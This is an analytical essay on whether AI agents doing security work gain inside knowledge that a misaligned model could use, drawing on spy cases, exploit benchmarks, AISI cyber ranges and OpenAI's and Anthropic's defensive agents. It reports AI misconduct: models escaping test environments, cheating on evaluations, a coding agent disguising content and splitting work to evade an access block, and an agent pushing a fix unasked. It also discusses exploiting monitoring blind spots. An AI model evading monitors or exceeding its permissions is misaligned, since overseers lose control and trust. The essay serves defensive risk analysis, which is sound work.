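Edward Snowden maintained computers for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. A systems administrator has to know how accounts, drives and permissions fit together, and needs wide access to repair them. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) found that Snowden used this access to search colleagues' personal drives and obtained some of their credentials by misleading them. He removed more than 1.5 million classified documents. The mass downloads began in the summer of 2012, and nobody stopped them. In May 2013 he told his supervisor that he needed medical treatment, then flew to Hong Kong. The first disclosures appeared in June.

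Snowden's access was decisive. His knowledge of the network no doubt helped him work out where to look, but an outsider with the same knowledge and no account could not have opened the drives. He also used his access to gain more. The committee found that he stole the answers to an employment test and used them to get a new position at the NSA.

The committee's account is one-sided. To avoid interfering with a possible trial, its staff did not interview Snowden, and they learned what his co-workers had said from officials who had read reports of the interviews. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports that Snowden and the reporter Barton Gellman both disputed the account's accuracy. The disputes it describes concern Snowden's education, injuries and character more than how he got the files.

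### Responders who became attackers

Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at the security company Sygnia, and Kevin Martin negotiated with extortionists for victims at DigitalMint, according to CyberScoop. Between April and December 2023, they and another negotiator, Angelo Martino, attacked several US organisations with *ransomware*, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They got the software from the criminal group BlackCat, whose administrators took 20% of any ransom, according to The Hacker News (2026). Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025 to conspiring to interfere with commerce by extortion, and each received four years in prison.

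The security staff had learned from their jobs how intruders get in, what responders do next and how victims behave under pressure. They attacked other organisations, so their cases are evidence of transferable skill rather than situational knowledge about an employer. An AI trained to respond to incidents would have this kind of skill wherever it was deployed.

Martino also betrayed his own clients, which is closer to the worry about defensive AI. The Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* describes how people hired to help victims betrayed them to ransomware gangs. Martino conspired with BlackCat against clients, joined Goldberg and Martin in the attacks, and was sentenced to 70 months. A client normally has to tell its negotiator how badly it needs its files back and how much it could pay. An extortionist cannot easily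 find this out, and in Martino's case the information was probably more valuable than any password.

### Secrets to steal and secrets that help

Hanssen and Ames are poor evidence about AI in one important respect. They stole mostly knowledge, such as the names of sources, which their jobs already required them to have. An AI can know where model weights are stored without having the weights. For exfiltration, the relevant part of these cases is the knowledge that helped the spies steal secrets or avoid being caught: who might expose them, which logs nobody read, and whom the investigators suspected.

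Hanssen and Ames already had such broad access that their knowledge did little to help them get documents. It helped them more in staying hidden, sometimes decisively. Hanssen could not have warned the KGB about the CIA officer under suspicion without reading the FBI's files. The comparison is closer for sabotage, because the harm may consist of spoiling an investigation or disabling a sensor, and Hanssen and Ames did both.

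The cases also suggest that knowledge can affect intent. Hanssen told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. Ames said that he might not have started in 1985 if he had known about the polygraph test coming in 1986. Both men had other motives, and offenders' later explanations deserve some suspicion. But if they were telling the truth, knowing that the monitoring was weak helped them decide to spy. A misaligned model that weighs the chance of detection might also behave well until it learned from its security work that the chance was small.

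### What larger samples can show

The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs cites two counts of spies that extend beyond the famous cases, which are too few to show how often security staff betray their employers. One found 80 employees of the US government and its contractors convicted of espionage between 1982 and 1999. The other found 117 Americans whom the government had prosecuted for espionage between 1945 and 1990, or against whom there was clear evidence. Money seemed to be the main motive, and most had volunteered to a foreign agency rather than being recruited.

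Neither count separates out people in protective jobs, and neither gives a rate, which would require knowing how many people had similar access and did nothing wrong. The Ames inquiry gives a rough idea of the rate. As far as anyone knows, almost none of the 198 CIA employees on the joint team's list sold what they knew, although it could have been very damaging.

All such figures omit undetected spies. Some certainly exist, because the FBI knew nothing of Hanssen's first period of spying until he described it after his arrest. If he had stopped for good in 1981, he would probably be missing from the figures too. Insiders who understand the monitoring well are more likely to stay hidden, so the known cases may understate how useful such knowledge is. But inquiries concentrate on the most damaging cases, which makes insiders as a group look more dangerous than they are.

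### "Special understanding" as a form of access

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argue that government agencies should treat the models they deploy as possible insider threats, as Anthropic already does with its agents. Their definition of an insider threat covers unintended damage as well as deliberate misuse. They follow the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in counting a "special understanding" of an organisation as a kind of authorised access, because it could help someone exploit weaknesses in its systems and procedures.

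This broad definition is useful in practice because it treats understanding as a form of access. Revoking a password then removes only part of an insider's access, so a security team should record what each agent has learned as well as which systems it can reach. But it is better to separate understanding from access when predicting harm, because Snowden needed an account no matter how much he understood.

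Pistillo and colleagues go further and call the insider risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. They point out that models in research settings have lied, tried to disable oversight and tried to copy their weights, but they grant that this does not show how models will behave in normal use. Their paper is a policy argument and reports no experiments. The comparison with human cases supports the recommendation to monitor models, but several differences between humans and models are large enough to change what the monitoring should look for.

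### Where the analogy breaks down

Some of the evidence against Ames and Hanssen came from their lives outside work. Ames's spending exposed him. Hanssen's wife caught him with a Soviet message in 1981, and in 1990 his brother-in-law, another FBI agent, reported that she had found $5,000 in unexplained cash, but a supervisor dismissed the report. Hanssen thought that a requirement to disclose his finances would have deterred him more than any other measure. A misaligned model would have no personal finances or family to provide such evidence, which raises the risk and means that its developer has to find evidence in what the model does on the job.

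A developer can see far more of its agents' activity than the FBI could see of Hanssen's. Hanssen picked up secrets in lunch conversations that nobody recorded, whereas a developer can record every file an agent opens and every command it runs. This lowers the risk considerably if somebody reads the records, which the FBI failed to do. People cannot read the records of thousands of agents in full, so the developer needs software to pick out what matters. An agent that helps run that software may learn what it misses.

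Being able to copy a model also helps its developer test it. The CIA gave Ames two polygraph tests in nine years, and his examiners had to guess what his nervousness meant. A developer can put copies of a model into the same tempting situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, and none of the copies will remember the earlier attempts unless someone lets them. The tests are informative only if the copies cannot distinguish them from real work. A model that has spent time inside the real systems, and can remember what they look like, might be better at recognizing a test.

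An AI instance that forgets each task poses even less risk, because it cannot build up the kind of knowledge that Hanssen drew on after 25 years of experience. In 1993 he went back to a section he had left and retrieved a list of double agents using a system he had built. But if instances share notes, one could read in a minute what hundreds of others took months to find out.

The most worrying difference is that instances of one model may share its dispositions. Most of Hanssen's and Ames's colleagues were loyal and formed part of the defence, and one of them reported Ames's expensive house. If a model is misaligned, the instances that sort alerts, review that work and investigate complaints may all be misaligned in the same way. A two-person approval rule assumes that the two people will not both be traitors, and that assumption may not hold for two instances of the same model. Shared dispositions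 help the defender in one respect, because catching one instance in a deliberate betrayal is strong evidence about all the others, whereas arresting Ames did not expose Hanssen.

It is also easier to act on such evidence against a model than against a person. CIA investigators worried that restricting Ames's access would alert him, and he kept much of it while they collected proof. In 1993 a change to the computer system gave him access to more. A developer can stop an instance of a model in the middle of a task without a pretext. But if it distrusts the model as a whole, it has to withdraw every instance, possibly during an incident when it has few other defenders.

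An AI could misuse what it knows much faster than these people did. Ames spied for almost nine years before his arrest, Hanssen for more than twenty with interruptions, and even Snowden's downloads took most of a year. A monthly audit would have been frequent enough to catch any of them, and would have stopped Hanssen in his first month on the case database. An agent can search a network and issue commands within minutes, so the same audit might come only after the damage was done.

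## Experiments on how much inside knowledge helps an attacker

We can't know how much longer Hanssen stayed free because he had access to the FBI's case files, since nobody can rerun his career without that access. With an AI model, researchers can repeat the same attack and change only what the model knows at the start. They have done this for knowledge of single software flaws, but the evidence about knowledge of a whole company's network is less direct.

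### One flaw, with and without a description

The largest effect comes from an early experiment in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), which tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 publicly known flaws in real software. Nearly all had an entry in a public catalogue, which describes each flaw briefly and often doesn't explain how to exploit it. With the description and five tries at each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%). Without the description, it exploited one (7%).

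Without descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one. If a description only told the model where to look, we would expect a success rate of about one in five with it, far below 87%. The descriptions may also have hinted at how to use the flaws, or GPT-4 may have used up much of its working context on the search. It took about as many actions either way, an average of 24 with the description and 21 without, which Fang and colleagues suspected was partly due to its limited context.

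The descriptions did nothing for weaker models. GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models failed on all 15 flaws even with them.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with 40 critical flaws in web applications, three agent designs and a newer model, GPT-4o. The gap was much smaller, but its exact size is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. The results section gives a best score of 13% without descriptions of the flaws and 25% with them, while the introduction gives 13% as the best score with descriptions. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the original results as 10% without descriptions and 12.5% with them, a difference of one flaw in 40. It uses a corrected version of the benchmark because an audit found problems with the original evaluation design.

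One of the three agents, AutoGPT, did better without the descriptions. Zhu and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it sometimes came across an easier flaw than the one in the catalogue. For instance, it got into a payroll program through a weakness in the login form. A large system usually offers an attacker more than one way in, so an accurate tip about one weakness may help little, or even lead the attacker to try a harder method. The descriptions did shorten AutoGPT's average run from about an hour to under five minutes. The other two agents' times changed much less, and one of them took longer.

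### When every model has the patch

Newer studies mostly give all models the same information, so they show how much skill matters once an attacker knows the flaw. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Each model got a description of the flaw and the patch that repairs it. Eight publicly available models could usually reach the faulty code, but only one of them, GPT-5.5, ran code of its own choice, and it did so on a single flaw. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, did so on 18.

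Lee and Brumley also tried coaching the models partway through an attempt. This could save time and money, but it didn't seem to give the models new abilities. An insider's notes might have a similar effect, though only a coach can respond to mistakes.

A published patch shows attackers where a flaw is, and many computers stay vulnerable until their owners install it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, measured how quickly Anthropic's models could use patches to build exploits. They gave six models the patches for 18 flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight, Opus 4.8 for two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 for one each. A harder test used 21 flaws in the core of Windows and gave the models no source code. Mythos Preview was the only model to gain full control of the machine, which it did through eight of the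 flaws.

Neither study tested models without the patch, so neither measures how much the patch helped. But a defensive AI that writes a patch has the information in it before anyone can install it. Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. If a company takes a few days to fix the flaws in its backlog, an agent that has read the backlog has plenty of time to exploit them.

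The Windows results also weaken the case for leaving a flaw unfixed because it looks too hard to exploit. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of these, and it used one of the "unlikely" ones to gain full control. Judgments about how hard a flaw is to exploit may be based on what human attackers can do.

In other tests, the model gets no hints. Anthropic reports that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for a way to run code on a remote machine, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. In one benchmark in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model gets an objective on a real system but isn't told where to look. A strong model can evidently succeed without hints in some cases. But these tests weren't also run with hints,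 so they can't show how much faster the model would have been with them.

### From one flaw to a network

An intruder who wants a developer's model weights may need a dozen steps. A description of one flaw helps with only one of them, while an attack graph of the company would show which steps connect. Fang and colleagues' result therefore doesn't imply that a network map would make an agent 13 times as likely to succeed, and the small gap in CVE-Bench doesn't imply that a map is useless. A map could be more useful than a description because it helps with every step, or less useful because an agent that is already inside can draw much of the map by looking around.

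The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses *cyber ranges*, which are simulated practice networks, to measure attacks on whole networks. Its range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, as a defensive AI would, but has to explore it.

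AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in the spring of 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack on "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. Later models have gone further, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first on "The Last Ones", ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

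Models need less help than they did. When OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, neither model could complete either of two simulated-network scenarios unless the testers supplied solution code. About a year later, models were completing AISI's ranges on their own. But the scenarios were different, and solution code helps far more than a map, so we can't infer from this comparison how much a map would have helped at either date.

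It is also unclear how much of a model's effort goes into discovering the network's layout. AISI's posts plot steps completed against *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, without separating exploration from attack. One result suggests that the initial exploration isn't the main obstacle. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. A map that only sped up the early steps would have helped GLM-5.2 little. But an intruder has to keep exploring as it reaches each new part of the network. AISI cannot tell whether models stall because they lack hacking skill or because they struggle to sustain a long plan, and a map might help with the plan.

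A map of the network wouldn't save an attacker much money. A full run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so skipping the exploration could save at most that much. The biggest advantage of inside knowledge is probably that it helps an intruder avoid alarms, which the ranges don't measure. They have no active defenders, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would trigger security alerts, so it can try every machine at no risk. In a real company, that kind of exploration often gives an intruder away.

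Range scores also need some caution because models sometimes break the rules. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI describes AISI range tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol twice took unauthorised actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. AISI thinks one possible cause was that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet.

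### AISI's attack on its own platform

One exercise came closer to the conditions inside an AI developer. As AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes, staff spent two weeks in 2026 using several models to look for mistakes in the set-up of AISI's own research platform. They worked on a separate copy that held no real data but had the same defences as the original. They tried three approaches:

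- A coding agent read the platform's source code as a security reviewer.
- An autonomous agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that researchers shouldn't see.
- A security researcher directed a model and approved each action before it ran.

Reading the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate trade-offs, and others had protections elsewhere in the code that the model hadn't checked. The engineers who knew the platform best had to sort through the reports, so this approach took the most human time. Both approaches that used the running system found a previously unknown five-step route that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens.

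Access to the running system seems to have been more useful than knowledge of its design. The approaches also differed in tools and in how much people helped, so the exercise was not a controlled comparison. Still, it suggests that a defender's list of possible flaws would be much more valuable to an attacker once engineers have checked which ones are real, since the unchecked list would be mostly noise. A hardening agent that stays on the job will see the results of that check.

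A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use credentials. An agent with inside knowledge of which credentials worked would not have needed repeated attempts. An agent that had sorted alerts on that network might have been able to predict which system would flag such attempts. AISI did not test either possibility.

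### What an agent worked out by itself

*Situational-awareness evaluations* test what a model can work out about itself and its surroundings. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, published in April 2026, reports one such test. AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a *sandbox* (an isolated testing environment) on its research platform. At first the agent had no outside network access except an internal relay to language models. AISI then asked it to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there.

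The agent found AISI's name in the network settings and worked out an employee's full name from a username. It identified the cloud provider and the hardware, and it worked out how the platform authorises requests and passes them to language models. A single request gave it the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had fine-tuned for its research. It used these names to reconstruct an accurate timeline of AISI's research themes. AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found new ways to recover the same information.

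OpenClaw had no security job, so the test is evidence that a model can learn a good deal about its surroundings without one. It learned mostly how those surroundings were laid out, and it also found ways around some of the sandbox's restrictions. AISI does not report that OpenClaw found gaps in monitoring or a backlog of flaws elsewhere on the platform, which a defensive agent would be more likely to see.

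The agent was also following instructions when it explored. A misaligned model that explored the same way during a coding task would leave a record of searches unrelated to the task. For an agent that investigates alerts, the same searches can pass as part of the job, so a security role could make gathering this knowledge much less likely to raise suspicion, even when other agents could also get it.

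OpenClaw worked out that it was probably in a test. AISI warns that removing more detail might not prevent this, because an unusually empty environment can also suggest a test. Developers have an advantage over the employers of human spies because they can test an AI repeatedly, but those tests are harder to rely on if the AI can recognize them.

### Inside knowledge of safeguards

Tests by humans provide a little evidence about how knowledge of monitoring helps an attacker. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a July 2025 report on the safety of that product, describes how AISI's staff tried to get past the product's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave them non-public material, including its policy text and the written reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. OpenAI says this made it easier for them to find weaknesses than it would be for malicious users. Over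 four rounds, they found seven "universal" attacks, which work on many different requests, and OpenAI patched them all.

Nobody gave the same testers the same task without the extra material, so we don't know how many of the seven they would have found anyway. Getting past a filter on conversations is also different from moving through a network unnoticed. Still, an AI that reviews other agents' transcripts, or checks why an alert did or didn't fire, would read material similar to what these testers had.

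### Whether the advantage shrinks

Fang and colleagues' experiment is the best support for the view that inside knowledge greatly multiplies an attacker's chances. The range results and the OpenClaw test suggest instead that its value shrinks as models get better at finding things out for themselves. Both views could be right at different levels of skill. The weakest models gained nothing from a description because they couldn't act on it, while GPT-4 gained a great deal, and a model that can find nearly every flaw unaided has little left to gain.

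Suppose an attack succeeds only if the model finds a way in, uses it and stays undetected. If the model finds the way in one time out of three, as GPT-4 did, telling it the way in triples its chance of success, all else being equal. If it would find the way in nine times out of ten, telling it raises the chance by only a ninth.

The chance of staying undetected doesn't depend on skill in the same way. If each exploratory action has a 2% chance of setting off an alert that somebody acts on, an agent that needs 30 actions to find its target has a 55% chance of getting there unnoticed. With a map, it might need only five actions, which would raise the chance to 90%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a map could be very useful even to an agent that never fails at the hacking itself.

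A more skilled model could also explore with fewer and quieter actions. Skill would help less with finding blind spots in the monitoring. An intruder usually gets no sign of whether an action was recorded, so even a very capable model may have little to learn from. Knowledge of layout and of individual flaws is therefore probably losing value as models improve, while knowledge of the monitoring probably keeps more of its value. The evidence for the first claim is reasonable but indirect. The second rests almost entirely on reasoning, because the ranges have no monitoring to evade.

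### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to compare an agent that has a defender's notes with one that starts from nothing, inside a realistic copy of an AI developer's systems. The developer would need to copy part of a research cluster, put worthless files in place of the model weights, and keep its real monitoring, with people on duty to respond to alerts. The attacking agent would get an ordinary account and an instruction to copy the dummy weights to an outside machine. Across the runs, the model, the account and the token budget would stay the same, and only the notes would change:

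- no notes
- notes from an agent that had spent a month writing ordinary code there
- notes from an agent that had spent the month on security work
- the same security notes, used after another month of repairs and changes

The comparison between the coding notes and the security notes matters most for deciding which jobs to give a model, because it would show whether security work teaches a model anything useful to an attacker that ordinary coding does not. Agents should write the notes while doing real jobs, because a perfect map made by the experimenters would only show the most that such knowledge could help an attacker.

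Further runs could remove one kind of knowledge at a time from the security notes, such as the blind spots or the location of the weights. The knowledge whose removal hurt the attacker most would be the first to withhold from a defensive agent. The experimenters should also repeat the comparison with weaker and stronger models. If the notes helped stronger models less, that would support the view that inside knowledge is losing its value.

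Besides success rates, the experimenters would need to record how long each attack took, how many alerts it set off, and whether the responders stopped it before any files left. Sabotage would need separate runs because it can be much quicker than copying weights. Because the agent would be instructed to attack, the experiments would not show whether a model would choose to do so.

The experimenters would need about 42 runs with notes and 42 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60% at the usual significance level. Ten attempts, as in many of AISI's range results, would be too few, because a difference between 3 and 6 successes out of 10 could easily be due to chance. At $85 a run, the 84 runs would cost about $7,000 in tokens. Building the copy and paying the responders would cost far more.

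The copy would also need better isolation than some past tests had. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models reached real systems during a cyber evaluation. The notes would be dangerous because they would describe a real developer's weak points. A developer could publish the scores and keep the notes secret, but even the scores might reveal how good its monitoring is. Some developer may already have run a version of this experiment without disclosing it.

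## What AI systems learn when they do a lab's security work

No developer has published an attack that starts from a defender's notes, but OpenAI and Anthropic have described their own defensive agents in enough detail to show what such notes would contain. Both companies also sell security products. OpenAI ends its account of its defences by inviting readers to apply for its cyber models. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* advertises a code scanner and mentions that the company's own teams use Claude for security. The companies have reason to publish flattering statistics and to leave out anything an attacker could use. Their lists of what the agents read are probably more reliable than their success rates, though access to a company's internal information is part of what they are selling.

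### The Defense Factory

In 2026 OpenAI declared an internal "code red". More than 250 people from its security, applied and research teams looked for weaknesses across more than 100 service areas, and the work took priority over everything except critical business operations. OpenAI is turning this sprint into a permanent operation called the Defense Factory, in which agents running on its Codex coding tool repeat a five-step loop.

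The loop starts with agents taking an inventory. They compare cloud records, deployment settings and lists of who runs which service, then link each exposed entry point to the code behind it and the team responsible. The MulVAL program showed that ordinary software could store such a map of a network and give a model information about one machine at a time. OpenAI uses agents to build the map, so at least some of them see it.

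Agents then use the inventory, the source code and a written account of likely threats to look for flaws and for attack paths that connect them. One set of instructions in OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* directs an agent to map *trust boundaries*, the points where one part of a system stops trusting another. The new findings join older reports in a single pool, and OpenAI identified 37% of findings as duplicates.

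Agents check whether flaws are real by building a working copy of the affected service and trying to trigger each one. OpenAI reproduced 19.5% of findings this way. Some of the rest may also be real, because a test can fail when the copy lacks a component or has the wrong settings. After this step, the false-positive rate was 0.81%. AISI's attack on its own platform suggested that a list of possible flaws becomes much more useful to an attacker once the real ones have been identified. In the Defense Factory, agents identify them and save the evidence.

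To assign each confirmed flaw to the right team, agents search ownership records, the issue tracker and staff messages. OpenAI reports that 90.6% of the assignments were accepted. An agent that does this work learns who is responsible for which system, which is not one of the four kinds of situational knowledge. This could still help it persuade or trick an employee into taking the weights, two of the escape routes that Jan Leike listed.

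Finally, agents write and test a patch, and people review consequential changes. Codex wrote all the patches, and OpenAI had to reverse only 0.53% of the fixes. Teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, before the inventory was complete, which supports the view that a defender can repair known flaws without seeing the whole network.

### What each run leaves behind

The Defense Factory deletes each test environment after its run so that one run can't contaminate the next, but it is designed to keep what the agents learned. Later runs start with the system map, the ownership records, the evidence from past investigations and the checks agents have already set up, so the agents can concentrate on changes and unresolved risks.

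OpenAI regards the same ability as dangerous in an attacker. Its reasons for urgency include agents that retain what they learn across sessions, build up a detailed understanding of a system and connect its weaknesses. How much each of its own instances learns depends on whether it can open the notes for every service or only for the one it is working on, and OpenAI has not described those permissions.

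Anthropic also passes lessons from one agent to others. Clinton says that when an agent finds a new class of bug, the company updates Claude's standing instructions so that future code avoids it. These instructions reach even coding agents that have no security job. Agents that review code can look up past incidents. A lesson about a kind of mistake is less useful to an attacker than a list of unfixed flaws, but an attacker could infer from it that older code may contain the mistake.

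### Merged but not deployed

Engineers *merge* a patch when they accept it into the company's main copy of the code. They *deploy* it when they install the new version on production machines. Deploying to a large fleet may take days, and any machine that misses the update keeps the flaw. If the issue tracker marks a flaw as fixed once the patch is merged, people may stop watching it while it can still be exploited.

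OpenAI found such a gap when it checked its own repairs. It then expanded its checks of deployed fixes and began marking those it had confirmed. The company has not yet let the system reopen unconfirmed issues automatically, because it is still working out how to allow for normal deployment delays.

Suppose agents have merged 200 patches and confirmed that 150 of them work on live machines. The other 50 form a list of flaws that may still be open, though some will already have been fixed by patches that nobody has retested. For each flaw, the records contain a description, the patch and, where an agent reproduced the flaw, evidence of how to trigger it. Mythos Preview needed almost an hour to turn a Firefox patch into its first working exploit, and an agent with these records could skip some of that work. Faster deployment shortens the time each flaw stays on the list, but unless deployment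 is instant there will always be a list, and an agent that verifies repairs has to read it.

### Tests of the research environment

After its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI had its own models search critical parts of its research systems for weaknesses. It is also investing in continuous tests in which models simulate attacks on the barriers that isolate research jobs and networks, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By October it had used its strongest models to test the environment where it trains and evaluates new ones. According to *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated across tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

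This is the published case closest to the worry about defensive AI. A model trying to copy itself out of a training environment would need this kind of path, whereas a flaw in a customer-facing service may be many steps from the weights. OpenAI also points out that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training. The company strengthened its defences before resuming frontier training, so these paths presumably no longer work. What the agents learned about the kinds of mistake OpenAI makes could last longer, if the company kept the transcripts and a later model read them or trained on them.

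Repeated tests also keep an agent's knowledge current as the company changes its systems. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI argues that a few seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can open an unintended gap, so companies should have agents keep trying to break their most important protections. Brockman describes similar work across OpenAI's products and infrastructure, where models continuously look for attack paths, accounts with too many permissions and unintended trust between systems.

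Ending the tests would leave the gaps for somebody else to find and keep the testers from learning about them. It also wouldn't make the environment any safer from the models inside it, since the models that broke out in July were not doing security work.

### CLUE

Monitoring teaches an agent more about what people and programs normally do than about flaws. Anthropic (2026) describes CLUE (Claude Looks Up Evidence), which a team led by the engineer Jackie Bow built over several months. CLUE makes the first assessment of every incoming alert. Claude looks for context in staff messages, internal documents, code and data warehouses, then gives the alert a label, such as malicious or expected behaviour, and a confidence score. Analysts can also ask questions in plain English about any security-critical log. In one demonstration, CLUE checked whether three contractors had, in the previous two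 months, opened documents they shouldn't have. This took minutes, and Bow estimates that a person would have needed at least half a day.

In 30 days, CLUE made about 27,000 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a search. It averages 25 per investigation, so it ran roughly 1,080 investigations, or 36 a day. Anthropic stores the transcript of each one, and these transcripts are becoming a knowledge base that Claude can search. At the same rate, the knowledge base would hold about 13,000 investigations after a year. Bow's team expects it to become an organisational memory that no human analyst could maintain.

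Such a memory would contain a lot about the infrastructure's layout, because Claude reads code to learn what a service does and queries logs to see who uses it. It would probably also reveal blind spots. The transcripts record how Claude reached each conclusion, so they show which odd-looking activity it dismissed and why. An intruder who had read them could try to make an attack resemble a familiar false alarm. Bow's team also hopes to have CLUE agents hunt for suspicious patterns that match none of the team's detection rules. To do that well, an agent would have to work out what the rules miss.

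The team considered giving Claude a fixed procedure for each type of alert, but chose instead to limit which tools and data Claude can use and leave the strategy open, because Claude sometimes found useful context in places the team would not have told it to look. The same alert may therefore lead to different investigations on different days, which Anthropic counts as a strength. This variation also makes misuse harder to notice, because an irrelevant search stands out less when there is no usual sequence to compare it with. The search would appear in the transcripts, but at 900 tool calls a day, people can realistically read only a sample of them.

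Before CLUE, about one in three alerts was a false positive. That rate has since fallen to 7%, but it measures wasted effort and doesn't show how many real attacks CLUE misses. Anthropic reviews Claude's labels and tracks disagreements, but it is still learning how often Claude catches things the analysts would have missed, and vice versa. Brockman writes that models at OpenAI assess almost all initial alerts before a person sees them. A misaligned agent with this job could do serious harm by labelling a real attack as harmless, and it would need hardly any knowledge of the network to do so.

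### Coding agents and their safeguards

A model can be exposed to sensitive information without doing security work. OpenAI's internal coding agents write software and have no security role, but Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that they can reach selected company systems and read the documentation and code behind their safeguards. In some cases they can also try to change the safeguards.

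A monitor built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model reads each agent session within 30 minutes of its end, including the agent's written reasoning and every tool call, and sends suspicious cases to people. In five months it covered tens of millions of sessions. No real session reached the highest severity level, and about 1,000 sessions set off moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported separately and found further cases. Tarre reports that OpenAI cannot yet say with confidence how many problems the monitor misses in ordinary use. The lack of real cases at the highest severity level is therefore only modest evidence that nothing serious happened.

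An agent might use what it knows about monitoring to avoid detection. In one case, a coding agent that met an "Access is denied" error tried several ways around the restriction, disguising suspicious content and dividing its work into small steps so that no single step looked alarming. It eventually switched to an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the behaviour, and rewording them made similar incidents rarer but did not end them. Tarre does not report that the agent had read the safeguards' code, so a general idea of what reviewers look for may have been enough for it to attempt this.

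OpenAI has also disclosed that less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from custom or local set-ups, goes unmonitored. At OpenAI's volume that could still be thousands of sessions, and an agent that can read the monitoring code might work out whether its own session is one of them. OpenAI was working to close the gap.

Across all its instances, the monitoring model reads whatever the coding agents read, along with their reasoning about it, so it sees more kinds of activity than any single coding agent does. But each instance needs only the session it is monitoring, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the instances share a memory as the Defense Factory's agents do. Each instance may therefore see only a small part of the activity that the model monitors.

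### An agent with three permissions

Anthropic's alert agent has much narrower access than CLUE. Its three permissions let it write documents, post messages and read logs from live systems, but not deploy a fix.

After a model upgrade, the agent used the company's Slack to ask another Claude instance to push a fix, though nobody had told it to. Human review stopped the request, as Anthropic had designed it to. Clinton said the episode taught him to limit what an agent can reach and do, rather than rely on its instructions or on beliefs about the model's capabilities.

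As far as Clinton's account shows, the agent's permissions had not changed, but the upgraded model found a new use for one of them. Anthropic had let the agent post messages so that it could report its findings, and the same permission gave it indirect access to another instance that could change code. To use that access, the agent had to know that the other instance existed, what it could do and how to contact it. These facts are part of the infrastructure's layout, but a conventional map of machines and firewalls would not include them.

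The agent seems to have been trying to get the fault repaired, and it posted its request in a channel that people can read, so the episode is not evidence of hostile intent. A misaligned agent could have sent a similar message with a harmful patch attached, and the human reviewer would then have had to recognise the harm. Anthropic did not respond by banning agents from talking to each other. Clinton writes that they now routinely do so on Slack, and that Anthropic logs every message.

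The permission to write documents could also spread knowledge between agents. The alert agent writes a *post-mortem*, a report on what failed and why, and CLUE searches internal documents and staff messages for context. If CLUE can open the post-mortems, it can read what the alert agent learned from the logs, even though neither can access the other's memory.

### What Claude gets wrong in an incident

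Anthropic's engineers also use Claude when something breaks. In a March 2026 talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, one of them, Alex Palcuie, describes two files that he gives it. One explains how a customer's request travels from the outer servers, through machines that check quotas, to the machines that run the model. The other, which staff share across the company, lists the most important data tables and explains how Claude can find out more. An instance with these files has much of the layout from the start, without the exploration that might give an intruder away.

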